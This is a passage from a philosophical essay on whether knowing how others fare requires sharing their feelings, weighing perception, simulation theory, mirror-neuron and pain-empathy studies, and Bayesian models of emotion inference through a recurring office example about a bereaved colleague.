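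Critics doubt that this is perception. Vance and Werner mention the objections that wrongness has no distinctive look, and that we perceive only what acts on us, whereas most philosophers think moral properties cause nothing. Audi answers the first by saying that we should no more expect a sense of injustice to be like a picture than we expect hearing a lie to be. But some of his cases could equally be fast inferences. In one, a babysitter eats the last piece of chocolate cake and later accuses a child of eating it. Someone who saw both events may seem to hear the wrong in the accusation, or may have inferred it so quickly that it felt like hearing. Audi replies that the observer's belief does not rest on a premise, whatever goes on in her brain.

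A weaker claim is enough to explain how people notice suffering. Vance and Werner argue that attention tends to go to features that make a moral difference, such as a wince, and that redirecting attention can change what people judge and decide. On this view, Paul and Joan only have to notice Ruth's tired voice, whether or not they can also see wrongness.

### Emotion as a selector

When Joan looks up from her desk, she could consider endlessly many facts. The printer is low on paper, Ruth's coat is blue, a window is open, and Ruth has not touched her lunch. Joan cannot examine every fact to see whether it matters, and she cannot decide which facts are worth examining without already having some idea of which ones matter. Something has to select among the facts before reasoning can start. Philosophers call this difficulty a version of the frame problem.

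On a view associated with the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, emotion selects what we notice. A frightened person alone in a house hears every creak, and a jealous husband notices the second wine glass. Paul's pang would similarly make him notice the untouched lunch and not the blue coat. A judge without emotions might then never think to ask about Ruth, despite being able to answer any question about her correctly.

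The argument gives good reason to think that something must select what we notice, but less reason to think it must be emotion. Drivers notice brake lights without being afraid of them. Jennifer Lyn Wright compares moral perception to the refined perception that experts rely on. Sabina Vaccarino Bremner finds another candidate in Kant, who held that reflective judgement picks out the relevant particulars. Rules may also help with the selection. According to Peter Shiu-Hwa Tsu, "generalists" think rules play an essential part in moral perception and "particularists" deny it.

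Even if noticing requires emotion, the emotion need not be shared. Paul might notice Ruth's lunch because he is fond of her, or because he snapped at her yesterday and feels guilty. And if Hume is right that Paul must recognise Ruth's grief before he can share it, his own grief cannot have made him look at her face, though it could keep him looking. A defender of shared feeling might answer that people catch moods before they are aware of having seen anything. But that would be emotional contagion, and Paul might still blame the weather for his mood and not notice Ruth's grief.

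### Noticing without the pang

A defender of the predictive route can say that Joan has other ways of directing her attention, such as estimating whether it is worth finding out how Ruth is. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that Ruth is struggling badly, and that if so, finding out would let her spare Ruth ten hours of misery. Asking would then spare Ruth an expected two hours of misery and take five awkward minutes, so Joan should ask. In general, she should ask whenever the probability of trouble multiplied by the good she could do exceeds the burden of asking.

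But Joan cannot do this sum for every colleague and every possible trouble, because they are as endless as the facts in the office. Something must first have led her to consider Ruth. The sum also depends on Ruth's misery mattering to Joan, who needs a reason to want the answer even if she feels no pang.

Learned cues could supply the candidates. Joan might have learned from experience to treat a recent death or an untouched lunch as a reason to look more closely, until doing so became automatic. Vance and Werner describe an experiment by Gantman and van Bavel that gives some evidence that moral content can catch attention quickly. Participants saw words flashed on a screen for 40 to 50 milliseconds, and they identified moral words such as "victim" and "justice" more often and faster than non-moral words of similar length and frequency. The moral words were also more arousing, but this did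 not fully explain the effect. However, reading a word is very different from noticing a grieving colleague, and because moral words are related in meaning, seeing one may have made the next easier to read.

The office could also impose a duty to check. If the manager has to speak to each bereaved employee two weeks after the bereavement, the manager will ask Ruth how she is even if nobody likes her. But such a duty covers only what its author thought of. Reuven Shlozberg (2008), in *Moral Meaning and Moral Responsibility Between Selfhood and Otherness*, takes Arendt to have realised at Eichmann's trial that people who rely only on laws and norms can do evil in their daily work without seeing anything wrong with it. A duty to check on staff welfare in Eichmann's office would not have covered the people on the trains.

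Emotional attention also has gaps. Paul can feel a pang only at what he encounters, so he may miss a colleague who works in another city or hides grief well, and M's dislike of D shows how long a person can misread someone she knows. Even arbitrary groups can shift attention. In a study by Rahal and colleagues, which Vance and Werner also discuss, participants were divided into two groups, the Giants and the Titans, and gave less attention and less money to members of the other group when deciding how to divide money. Feeling can also lead people to look away. In another study, people who had chosen whom to sacrifice in an imagined dilemma tended to avoid looking at the victim, perhaps because they felt guilty. Such biases leave open whether empathy in general is a poor guide, but they do mean that a judge who relies on a pang to notice suffering will overlook some people.

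### When nobody puts the question

To find out whether noticing that someone is badly off depends on feeling, researchers would have to compare people's judgements when they are asked about it and when they are not. They could show participants a film of an ordinary day in an office, then ask one group whether anyone in it was badly off and ask the other only to divide next week's work among the staff. If feeling draws people's attention to those who are badly off, participants who rarely share others' feelings should do as well as anyone else in the first group but worse in the second. If learned cues can also draw their attention, training in what to look for should close the gap.

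Most experiments ask participants directly about a person's situation, so they don't test whether participants would notice unprompted that someone is badly off. Studies of patients who cannot feel pain ask them to rate pain they are shown, and tests of language models can likewise miss a difference between what a model answers when asked and what it applies. The eye-tracking studies that Vance and Werner collect have the same limitation. Garon and colleagues showed people pictures of everyday dilemmas, such as whether to return a lost wallet, and found that those who looked more often at the faces gave better moral justifications for their choices. But the participants knew they had to make a choice, and people who reason carefully may simply look at faces more.

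An experiment by Teoh and colleagues gives better evidence that attention affects decisions. Each participant accepted or rejected proposals to change the $50 that they and an anonymous partner would each receive by default. When participants had only a second and a half to decide, their generosity depended on whose payment they looked at first. This held even when the experimenters chose at random which payment they saw first. When they had ten seconds, the first look made no difference. So changing the order of information, which involves no feeling for the partner, can change how someone treats him. This supports the predictive side, though participants saw the partner's payment on the screen and didn't have to discover that he was affected.

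Researchers in Milan ran an experiment closer to Blum's train example. According to Nautilus' *Seeing a Superhero on the Subway Makes People More Likely to Surrender*, a woman wearing a prosthetic belly boarded a packed subway car, and someone offered her a seat 38 per cent of the time. When a man dressed as Batman got on through another door, the figure rose to over 67 per cent. Nobody asked the passengers anything, and Batman gave them no new information about how the woman felt. The surprise may have made the passengers look up, although the researchers could not rule out that Batman reminded passengers of chivalry.

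Offering a seat is an action, however, and people may fail to do it for several reasons. Audi similarly says that the priest and the Levite who pass the wounded man in the parable of the Good Samaritan may have lacked moral perception, or may have seen his need but had other motives. To tell these explanations apart on the Milan subway, the researchers would have to ask the passengers who stayed seated whether they had seen the woman. To learn whether feeling made the difference, they would also need to know how readily each passenger shares other people's feelings.

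## Knowing others' feelings by reproducing them: simulation theory and mirror neurons

A passenger who looks up and notices a woman with heavy bags still has to work out how she feels. Philosophers have two main explanations of how people do this. According to "theory-theory", we apply general knowledge about minds, most of it tacit, to the person in front of us. According to simulation theory, we use our own mind as a model of hers, running it as if we were in her situation.

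Suppose someone in the office has thrown out a chipped mug that belonged to Ruth's father, and Joan wonders how Ruth will take it. If theory-theory is right, Joan relies on generalisations, for example that bereaved people treasure things the dead person used. She may be unable to state them, just as most people can't state the rules of their own grammar. If simulation theory is right, she imagines that her own father's mug has gone, and expects Ruth to react as she herself would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* calls simulation "process-driven rather than theory-driven", because simulators run the mental process themselves and don't need to store information about how other people's minds work.

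The modern dispute began in 1986, when Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently published papers criticising theory-theory. The idea of simulation is older, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gordon traces it to Hume and Smith on sympathy. Simulation theory attracted philosophers partly because it offered a reply to some who thought our everyday psychology was a badly mistaken theory. If people understand each other without using a theory, they have no theory that could be mistaken.

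### Gordon's and Goldman's versions

For Gordon, simulating Ruth means taking up her point of view. Joan imagines being Ruth, so that in her imagining "my father" means Ruth's father, and the missing mug looks like a loss from Ruth's point of view. Joan attends to the mug rather than to her own state of mind. She doesn't ask what she herself would feel and then infer that Ruth feels the same, and she doesn't have to assume that the two of them are alike.

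Alvin Goldman's version has more steps. Joan gives herself pretend beliefs and desires to match Ruth's, and feeds them into the mental processes she uses to react and decide for herself. These run "offline", meaning they produce a result without making her act. She then identifies the result in herself and attributes it to Ruth. She has to keep her own attitudes out of the simulation. If she thinks the mug was hideous and lets that influence the result, she may predict that Ruth will be relieved. Gordon objects that attributing the result to Ruth is an inference from oneself to someone else, which simulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

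In *Simulating Minds* (2006), Goldman distinguishes low-level from high-level simulation. Low-level simulation is automatic mirroring. Someone sees a disgusted face, a trace of disgust arises in her, and she takes the other person to be disgusted. High-level simulation uses the imagination, takes some effort and can deal with complicated states such as Ruth's feelings about the mug. It is close to Smith's change of places, while mirroring looks more like Hume's sympathy. However, Hume's spectator recognises the grief before feeling it, whereas Goldman's observer uses her own feeling to recognise the other's emotion.

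Only mirroring clearly requires the observer to reproduce a feeling. The easiest way to predict what a colleague will get when he multiplies 17 by 8 is to do the multiplication oneself, which requires no shared emotion. Joan might likewise imagine losing the mug and conclude "I'd be upset" without being upset. Simulation theory could therefore be true of her even if she doesn't share the feeling, so a defender of shared feeling who uses the theory as support would have to show that the simulation must be emotional.

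Simulation works badly when people differ. Paul likes to be busy when he is sad, so if he puts himself in Ruth's place, he may conclude that she would welcome the report. To correct this, he has to know that Ruth is different and how the difference matters, and such knowledge looks like theory. But nobody has written down the generalisations that theory-theorists would need to predict Ruth's reaction to every object on her desk. Many people probably use both simulation and theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Josef Perner began as a critic of simulation theory but later defended a hybrid of the two.

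### Neurons that fire for doing and for seeing

In the early 1990s, Giuseppe di Pellegrino, Vittorio Gallese, Giacomo Rizzolatti and their colleagues recorded from single neurons in the ventral premotor cortex of macaques, an area involved in planning hand movements. Some of these neurons, later called mirror neurons, fired both when the monkey grasped a piece of food and when it watched an experimenter do so. Goldman and Gallese first connected them with simulation theory, because they seemed to provide a mechanism for low-level mirroring.

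The monkeys were watching people pick things up, so the recordings are not direct evidence about emotion. They show only that the same cells fire in both situations. The experimenters did not test whether the monkeys understood what they saw, or whether they would have understood less without these cells.

Later researchers extended the idea to feelings. *The social and personality neuroscience of empathy for pain and touch* (Bufalari and Ionta, 2013) describes the influential "shared representation" accounts, on which we understand other people's emotions and sensations by activating the corresponding representations in ourselves. These accounts go beyond the macaque findings in claiming that cells or brain regions behave the same way for feelings as for grasping, and that this behaviour is how an observer knows what someone feels.

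The neuroscientist Gregory Hickok doubts the second claim even when it is applied to actions. He points out that people understand actions they cannot perform, and that patients who cannot produce speech because of brain damage can often still understand it. He thinks mirror neurons may help an animal choose its next movement in response to what it sees. Rizzolatti and the philosopher Corrado Sinigaglia accept that we can recognise actions in other ways, but hold that mirror neurons let us understand them "from the inside", as things we could do ourselves.

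This reply gives up the claim that mirroring is necessary for knowing what someone is doing. Applied to emotion, it would mean that Joan can know Ruth is grieving without sharing her grief, but Paul understands the grief better because he feels some of it. That may well be true. But Joan's judgement about the report depends on whether Ruth is suffering and how much, and it isn't obvious that she needs to feel any of the grief herself to find out.

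### Rats that watch another rat in pain

The best evidence for mirror neurons that respond to pain comes from rats. In *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019) used implanted probes to record from this brain region in 17 rats. The same region responds in people when they feel pain or see others in pain. Each rat watched another receive shocks to its feet, while in a control condition the shock went to a grid beside the other rat. On other trials, a laser painfully heated the observer's own paw or tail. To separate pain from fear, the researchers also played the observer a tone that it had learned to associate with shocks.

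The experimenters could isolate 84 cells and follow them through every session. Of these, 59 fired more when the other rat got the shock than when the grid did. Of those 59, 25 also responded to the laser but not the tone, 11 to the tone but not the laser, and three to both. So most of the cells that responded to another's shock and also to the observer's own pain or fear were selective for one of the two, more often pain.

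Carrillo and colleagues also asked whether the cells represent one's own pain and another's in the same code. They trained an algorithm to estimate how strong the other rat's shock was from how often the observer's cells fired, then applied it unchanged to the laser trials. Its estimates correlated with the laser's intensity at 0.66. But when they trained an algorithm on the laser trials and applied it to the shocks the rat had watched, the correlation was only 0.13. Some cells that carry a clear signal about the rat's own pain evidently carry little about another's. The decoding worked in both directions when the team used only 11 cells, but this is less surprising because they chose those cells for responding to both kinds of pain.

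The shocked rats squeaked and jumped during the second in which the observers' cells responded most. The observers did not squeak in the same way when the laser burned them, so the cells were not simply responding to the sound of squeaking. The observers' behaviour also fits a transfer of emotion better than the copying of a movement. *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents*, a review of this research, notes that observers do not copy the jumping, and that although rats that freeze more make their observers freeze more, the two do not freeze at the same moments.

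To test whether the region contributes to the behaviour, Carrillo and colleagues silenced it in six other rats with the drug muscimol and injected eight more with saline. The muscimol rats froze less than the saline rats when they watched another rat get shocked, but just as much when they heard the tone, so the drug had not simply made them unable to freeze. This is stronger evidence than the recordings, because silencing the region changed the behaviour. However, the drug silenced the whole region, including many cells without mirror properties.

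A rat that freezes when its neighbour is hurt may be afraid for itself, since whatever hurt the neighbour might hurt it next. Carrillo and colleagues raise this possibility and add that their results are evidence of emotional contagion, not empathy. The silencing therefore shows that the region helps a rat react to another's pain, but not that a rat needs the region to recognise that pain.

Rats react strongly to another rat's shocks only if they have received shocks themselves, so the experimenters shocked the observers weeks beforehand. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that a rat hears itself squeak while it is in pain, so that hearing a squeak later activates its pain cells. If they are right, a squeak is a learned cue, like the untouched lunch that Joan has learned to notice, except that it works through the rat's own pain system. They predict that earlier experience with the laser would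 prepare a rat less well, because the laser does not make it squeak.

### Rats that avoid hurting a neighbour

Valeria Gazzola and Christian Keysers also worked on Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues' *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats* (2020), which tested whether rats would change their behaviour to spare another rat. A rat could press either of two levers for a sugar pellet. Once it had shown which lever it preferred, the experimenters set that lever to shock a rat in the next compartment. Of 24 rats, nine switched significantly away from the preferred lever, cutting their use of it by 25 to 80 per cent. Only one of 14 rats switched when neither lever delivered shocks. None of eight switched when the neighbour received shocks regardless of which lever the rat pressed, so seeing a neighbour suffer did not make rats switch unless their own presses caused the suffering.

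The rats gave up only a little food for their neighbours. Three of seven still switched when the harmful lever delivered two pellets and the harmless one delivered one, but none of 11 did when it was three pellets against one. Only two of 14 rats that had never received shocks themselves switched. Silencing the anterior cingulate again had an effect, since rats given muscimol switched less than rats given saline.

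*Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress* reports similar behaviour. Rats were slower and less likely to press a lever when doing so would shock another rat, though they held back more often when they would be shocked themselves. *Exploring rodent prosociality*, a 2025 review, describes a later version of the lever task by Hess and colleagues, in which rats chose between a lever that gave food and shocked another rat and a lever that did neither. Female rats tended to deliver more shocks than males. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues had found no difference between the sexes, but their rats got food whichever lever they pressed.

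Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues warn against calling these rats kind, because a selfish motive would explain the results equally well. The neighbour's reactions may put the rat in an unpleasant state, which it avoids by using the other lever. Rats will also switch levers to avoid a loud noise or a bright light. In people, such a motive would be called personal distress rather than concern.

So the rats may respond without judging anything, and perhaps without knowing that another animal is suffering. If so, a feeling caught from another animal can sometimes be enough to change what an animal does. The separate claim that people need shared feeling to know how others feel requires showing that a creature without the feeling would not know.

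### Overlap in the human brain

Researchers can seldom record from single cells in people, so most of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow as an indirect sign of brain activity. In 2004, Tania Singer and her colleagues scanned women while their partners sat beside the scanner. A signal showed each woman whether she or her partner was about to receive a painful shock. The anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate, which contribute to the unpleasantness of pain, responded in both cases. Regions that register the location and sensory qualities of pain responded only when the woman herself was shocked. The women seemed to share the unpleasantness of their partners' pain but not its sensory detail.

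Claus Lamm, Jean Decety and Singer combined the results of many such experiments in a 2011 meta-analysis. It confirmed the overlap in the anterior insula and the cingulate cortex. It also showed that sensory regions respond more reliably when participants see a needle or an injured hand than when a symbol indicates that someone is in pain. Riečanský and Lamm (2019), in *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy*, suggest that many of the sensory and motor responses are best understood as observers preparing to protect themselves, as when people pull a hand back on seeing someone else cut theirs.

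Overlap of this kind is weaker evidence than it looks, because a voxel, the smallest unit a scanner distinguishes, pools the activity of a huge number of neurons. Some of those neurons might respond to feeling pain and others to seeing another in pain, and the voxel would look active both times. The rats' cingulate seems to be partly like this, with cells of different types mixed together along its length.

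Researchers use pattern analysis to try to get round the problem. They train a classifier on the fine pattern of activity across many voxels, rather than checking whether a region is active, then test whether a pattern learned from one kind of pain also identifies the other. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (Li, Racey and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2016 study of this kind by Anjali Krishnan and colleagues. They found one pattern that predicted how much pain participants felt, and another that predicted how much pain they attributed to people in pictures, for example of a trapped finger. Neither pattern predicted the other kind of rating. The pattern for felt pain drew on the insula and somatosensory cortex, whereas the one for seen pain drew on regions that people use to think about other minds. This is roughly what one would expect if observers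 worked out the pain instead of sharing it.

In the same year, Corrado Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues, including Singer, reported that patterns in the insular and cingulate cortex did carry over between felt and seen pain. The two results could both be true. Carrillo and colleagues observe that classifiers have carried over the difference between pain and no pain, but not differences between levels of pain. If that is generally so, the shared part of the code may indicate only that something bad is happening, and a judge would need another source of information to know how bad it is. The pain also differs between experiments. Those that use pictures show injuries that researchers could not ethically inflict on participants in a scanner, so the felt and seen pain are of different kinds.

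It is also unclear what the shared activity represents. The same regions respond to many painless events that are intense or grab attention, and Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied disgust and unfair treatment alongside pain. A pattern common to one's own pain and another's could represent unpleasantness, or anything that demands attention. *Oxytocin modulation of the insular cortex*, a 2026 review, describes an "interoceptive simulation" hypothesis, in which the insula maps another's distress onto the observer's sense of her own body and its front part generates a simulated bodily state. This hypothesis puts Goldman's mirroring in anatomical terms, but it concerns affective empathy and does not settle whether observers need the simulated state to recognise the distress.

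### People who feel the pain they see

Krishnan's participants may have included a few people who do share pain, but whose results were hidden by averaging. Li and colleagues tested this idea. As many as a quarter of people say they feel actual pain when they see someone hurt. Some feel it in the same place, such as their own finger when someone traps a finger, while others feel a general and more emotional pain. The team showed about 500 students 16 video clips of injections and minor sports injuries, then recruited 40 who reported either kind of pain and 25 who reported none.

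In a first session, each student sat next to the experimenter, both with electrodes attached. An arrow showed which of them would be shocked, and one, two or three lightning bolts showed whether the shock would cause no pain, low pain or high pain. Students who do not feel others' pain tended to rate their own shocks as worse than the experimenter's, even when the number of bolts was the same, while those who do feel it rated the two more equally. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that sharing pain and estimating it are not completely separate, since people who share more pain also attribute more pain to others.

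The influence could run in either direction. Perhaps the students felt more because they believed the experimenter was in more pain, as Hume would have expected. Li and colleagues mention a re-analysis of an earlier experiment on placebo painkillers, in which the effect on shared feeling depended on people's estimates of the other's pain. The ratings also can't show which group was more accurate, because the experimenter was acting and received no shocks, so the correct answer was always zero. If the shocks had been real and matched as the bolts implied, the students who felt them would have come closer, but a student could have done equally well by taking the bolts at face value.

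In the scanner, the students saw the same sort of cues. The groups did not differ in a standard analysis of which regions were active, but they did in a pattern analysis. A classifier could distinguish trials in which the student was shocked from trials in which the experimenter was, but less accurately for students who feel others' pain. This held across the regions that Li and colleagues examined. Their own pain and someone else's seem to be more alike in these students' brains.

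The evidence for a common code was patchier. A classifier trained on the students' own pain could detect the experimenter's supposed pain in three of eight regions. A classifier trained on the experimenter's supposed pain could detect the students' own pain in all eight, but it could not reliably detect the experimenter's pain, even though it had been trained on it. Li and colleagues think that the cues about the experimenter produced only a weak signal, but that training on it still allowed the classifier to detect the strong signal of real pain. When they compared the groups region by region, transfer from the experimenter's pain to the students' own differed significantly only in the left somatosensory cortex, where it worked better in students who feel others' pain.

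Those students reported thinking more about the other person than about themselves during the experimenter's shocks. On a scale from 0 (themselves) to 10 (the other person), they averaged about 6, compared with 4.3 for the rest. Feeling someone's pain evidently does not always turn attention away from that person, at least when the pain is mild and one cannot leave.

The most informative group may be the three-quarters of people who report no such pain. They rated their own pain near zero when the experimenter was shocked, but they could still say that she was in pain and distinguish a bad shock from a mild one. If this requires sharing her pain, they must share it without being aware of it, or share its unpleasantness without the pain. Someone who thinks sharing is necessary can claim either, but then has to explain how anyone could discover that such sharing was missing.

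### From overlap to knowledge

Even a perfect overlap would not show that the observer knows about the pain because of it. That is unlikely in the experiments with cues, since Singer's participants learned from a signal that their partners were about to be hurt, and Li's students could read the level of pain off the lightning bolts. Their brains may then have reproduced some of the pain, but as a consequence of knowing about it, like the pang Hume's spectator feels. Pictures and faces are a fairer test of mirroring, since the observer has to work out the pain from what she sees, but a scan too slow to separate recognition from reaction cannot show which came first.

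The response can also vary when observers have the same information about another person's pain. Bufalari and Ionta describe an experiment in which people watched someone who had earlier treated them unfairly receive pain. The insula and cingulate responded less than they did for a fair person, and areas associated with reward responded more. The observers still knew that the unfair person was being hurt and, if anything, enjoyed it.

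Riečanský and Lamm conclude that correlational studies cannot settle whether the activity reflects sharing the other's pain, and that researchers need to intervene in the brain. A few have done so in people. Bufalari and Ionta report that when Nadia Bolognini and colleagues disrupted activity in the primary somatosensory cortex, participants became worse at judging the emotional quality of a touch they saw someone else receive. This impairment is better evidence for simulation than any overlap in brain activity.

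It still does not show that sharing is necessary. Disrupting the method people usually use can impair their performance even if another method would work. Bolognini's participants had relied on that part of the brain all their lives and had no time to learn another method. To show that people cannot know a feeling without sharing it, researchers would have to find observers who never share it, give them every chance to learn its outward signs, and show that they still cannot tell when someone else has it.

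## Knowing others' welfare by inference

People who think prediction is enough can accept that most of us share feelings some of the time. In their view, sharing a feeling is just one way to learn how someone is doing, and a moral verdict depends on what we learn, however we learn it. Giving Ruth the report would be wrong because it would make a hard month harder. To reach that verdict, all Joan needs to know about Ruth is that her month is hard and how much harder the report would make it.

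We can also infer facts about others' welfare that we could not learn by sharing their feelings. Suppose the report would require a visit to the hospital where Ruth's father died, and nobody has told her about the visit yet. She feels no dread that Paul could share, but anyone who has read the plan can predict that she will. On Hume's account, even Paul's pang depends on an earlier inference.

This case depends on how good the inferences are. Joan's rule that grief rarely lifts in two weeks is crude, and people seem to know much more than that about each other's feelings. They judge whether someone will be envious or merely disappointed, often before they see the person's face. Two groups of researchers have tried to reproduce such judgements with computational models that have no feelings.

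### Lottery wheels

Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015), in *Affective cognition*, proposed that people reason about emotions much as they reason about anything else, by applying ordinary inference to an informal theory of what causes emotions and how emotions show. In the first experiment, a hundred people watched stick figures spin wheels with three prizes, such as $25, $60 and $100. After each spin, participants rated from 1 to 9 how happy, sad, angry, surprised, fearful, disgusted, content and disappointed the figure was.

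The team tested seven features of the spin, and three of them predicted most of the emotions. One was the amount won. Another was the prediction error, which is the amount won minus the average amount the wheel pays. If the three prizes above are equally likely, the wheel pays about $62 on average, so $60 is a slight letdown. On a wheel with prizes of $10, $20 and $60, the same $60 is twice the average. The remaining feature was the size of the prediction error, whether good or bad, which lets the model treat a shortfall differently from a windfall. When Ong and colleagues pooled data from three experiments, their estimates for happiness came to roughly this:

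happiness = constant + 0.041 × amount won + 0.036 × prediction error − 0.015 × size of prediction error

Apart from the effect of the amount itself, each dollar below the average subtracts 0.051 points, while each dollar above it adds only 0.021. In the pooled data, near misses also slightly reduced happiness. When someone won $60 with the pointer almost touching the $100 sector, the near miss lowered happiness about as much as losing $2.

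A second group of 122 people reasoned in the other direction. They could not see where the wheel had stopped, but they saw a chart of the figure's emotions and judged how likely each prize was. Bayes' rule gives the answer an ideal reasoner would reach:

P(prize | emotions) ∝ P(emotions | prize) × P(prize)

The first term on the right came from the first group's ratings, and the second from the size of each sector. With one adjustable number to allow for noise, the model's answers correlated with the group's at 0.81. Judgements from the two halves of the group correlated at 0.90, so a better model could have improved on this only slightly.

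Two further experiments combined clues. In one, 465 people saw the prize, the figure's face, or both. The model weighted each clue by how reliably it indicated an emotion. For people who saw both, its predictions correlated with their ratings at 0.81, compared with 0.73 for predictions from the face alone and 0.69 for predictions from the prize alone. In the other experiment, 150 people read a word the figure had supposedly said, such as "awesome", "meh" or "dang". The combined model's correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.57 for the word alone and 0.67 for the prize alone.

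People interpreted some of the words differently depending on the prize. Those who read only "dang" put the figure's happiness at 2.66. For one large prize, people put it at 8.18 when they saw the prize alone and at 8.75 when "dang" followed, presumably because they took the word to express delight. The model cannot reinterpret a word in this way, and Ong and colleagues leave that to future work. Joan faces the same difficulty with "I'm fine", which means less from someone whose father has just died than from someone back from a holiday.

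### Split or steal

Lottery players all want more money and have no decisions to make. In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) studied players who make a decision and want different things. On the British game show *Golden Balls*, two players promise each other to split a pot of money, then each secretly chooses "split" or "steal". If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Observers saw a player's photograph, the size of the pot and both choices, and predicted how strongly the player would feel each of 20 emotions.

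The model makes these predictions in three steps. First it works back from the player's choice to his motives. It assumes that players care about money, about not ending up with less than the other player, about not taking more than a fair share, and about what other people will conclude about each of these motives. For any mixture of motives, and any expectation about the opponent, it calculates how likely the player would be to split. Bayes' rule then reverses the calculation:

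P(motives, expectation | choice) ∝ P(choice | motives, expectation) × P(motives, expectation)

If Arthur splits, then according to the model he probably cares less about money than a thief would, and probably expected Bella to split too. Observers who judged the players' motives drew much the same conclusions.

In the second step, the model calculates Arthur's appraisals, or how he evaluates what happened against what he wanted and expected. Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, give the example of Amy, who wants to attend the local state college although her parents prefer a private one. If only the private college accepts her, she is disappointed, and if she blames her own application, she may also feel regret. For Arthur, the model calculates how much he got of what he wanted, how far that differed from what he expected, and what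 he would have got if he or Bella had chosen differently.

The last step turns appraisals into emotion words. Houlihan and colleagues had the model learn how to do this from the predictions of 554 observers, rather than defining the emotions themselves. It learned, for example, that players feel more gratitude when an opponent could have taken advantage of them and did not. If Bella steals, Arthur gets nothing whether he split or stole, but the model predicts more envy if he split and more regret if he stole.

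The team then tested the model on the predictions of 1,512 other observers. It scored 0.85 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.76 when the team stopped the model from inferring motives from the player's choice, and to 0.66 when they removed every motive except money. For instance, the money-only version could not explain why observers expected a player who split the pot to feel about as much joy as one who stole twice as much.

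The model did worse on differences between individuals. Observers in this test had read a few words about each player. They thought a software engineer would mind being exploited more than a city councilman would, and would be more envious when it happened. The model predicted such differences with an agreement of only 0.44, partly because the observers disagreed among themselves. Joan most needs this kind of knowledge, because she has to decide about Ruth and not about the average bereaved employee, though she has more information than a photograph and a job title.

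Both models show that a system without feelings can reproduce people's predictions about emotions as subtle as envy and gratitude, but not that those predictions are true. Ong's stick figures had no emotions to check the predictions against, and Houlihan and colleagues say that they compared their model with observers' predictions, not with the players' real emotions. If observers share a mistaken idea of how losers feel, a model that matches them perfectly will reproduce the mistake.

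The results also do not show that the observers themselves were calculating. Ong and colleagues describe what an ideal reasoner would conclude and make no claim about the mental process. Someone who imagined winning $60 might give the same ratings. The models also learned from people what leads to which emotion, and psychological theory would have been a poor substitute. Gandhi and colleagues, whose study mainly concerns language models, used theory to decide in advance which of four emotions a character in a story should feel. In stories about how safe and how expected an outcome was, the theory's prediction matched the majority's choice only 41 per cent of the time, while individual participants matched it 69 per cent of the time.

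### Whether to ring Ruth

The same kind of reasoning can tell Joan what to make of "I'm fine". Ruth says it at lunch, and that evening Joan wonders whether to ring her. Suppose that before lunch Joan thought there was a 0.7 chance that Ruth was distressed. She thinks Ruth would say "I'm fine" half the time if she were distressed, and 95 per cent of the time if she were not. The chance that Ruth is distressed and says it is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The chance that she is not distressed and says it is 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285. Altogether, then, the chance of hearing "I'm fine" was 0.635, and Joan's new estimate is

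P(distressed | "I'm fine") = 0.35 / 0.635 ≈ 0.55

Ruth's answer is some evidence that she is all right, but she is still more likely to be distressed than not. If she had said that she was not fine, the estimated probability of distress would have risen to about 0.96, because people who are fine hardly ever say otherwise.

Suppose a call would be worth +10 to Ruth if she is distressed and −2 if she is not, since it would interrupt a pleasant evening. If the chance of distress is 0.55, as Joan estimates, the call's expected value is 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 2 = 4.6. A call does Ruth more good than harm on average whenever that chance is above one in six, so Joan could be right to call even if her estimate is much too high.

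All of this measures what the call would do for Ruth. To decide what to do, Joan also needs a weight, w, for how much Ruth's welfare counts. If the call costs Joan one unit of her own evening, its value in her decision is

w × 4.6 − 1

If she counts Ruth's welfare as much as her own, w is 1 and the call is worth 3.6. If w is 0.1, the call is not worth the trouble. If w is 0, she has no reason to call for Ruth's sake, but she still correctly believes that Ruth is probably distressed and that a call would probably help.

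For a rival who wants Ruth's job, w might even be negative. He could do the same calculation, conclude that a kind word would help her, and therefore keep quiet. Ong and colleagues note that reasoning about emotions is useful both for healthy relationships and for "scheming for political power". Better information about Ruth could change the 0.7, the 0.5, the 0.95, the +10 or the −2, but neither Joan nor the rival could work out from it what w should be.

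The weight Joan gives Ruth's welfare when she judges can differ from the weight she gives it when she acts. She might think that Ruth's welfare ought to count fully, and that it would be wrong not to ring, yet stay on the sofa as if w were 0.1. She can learn how Ruth is doing by prediction, but she needs something else to reach a verdict, and perhaps something further to make her pick up the phone. A principle such as "everyone's welfare counts equally" would be enough for the verdict, and she can apply it without feeling anything at the time. A sentimentalist will ask why she accepts that principle and not the rival's.

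### Comparing Ruth's welfare with Joan's

Subtracting Joan's loss from Ruth's gain assumes that a unit of welfare is the same size for both women. Suppose Joan could predict every choice Ruth will make, including which gambles she would accept. Joan could multiply all the numbers she assigns to Ruth's welfare by ten and make the same predictions, because Ruth's choices depend only on how her own options compare with one another. So Joan could predict Ruth perfectly and still not know whether Ruth's +10 is a great relief or a slight one by Joan's standards.

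The economist John Harsanyi observes in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that we all compare people's welfare, although many economists and philosophers think we know too little about other minds for such comparisons to mean anything. He separates comparing levels of welfare, such as whether Ruth is worse off than Joan, from comparing differences, such as whether Ruth would lose more than Joan by writing the report. Ruth could be much worse off and still lose less, if work takes her mind off her father. Utilitarians have to compare differences because they want the greatest total welfare. John Rawls's maximin principle requires comparing levels because it gives priority to whoever is worst off.

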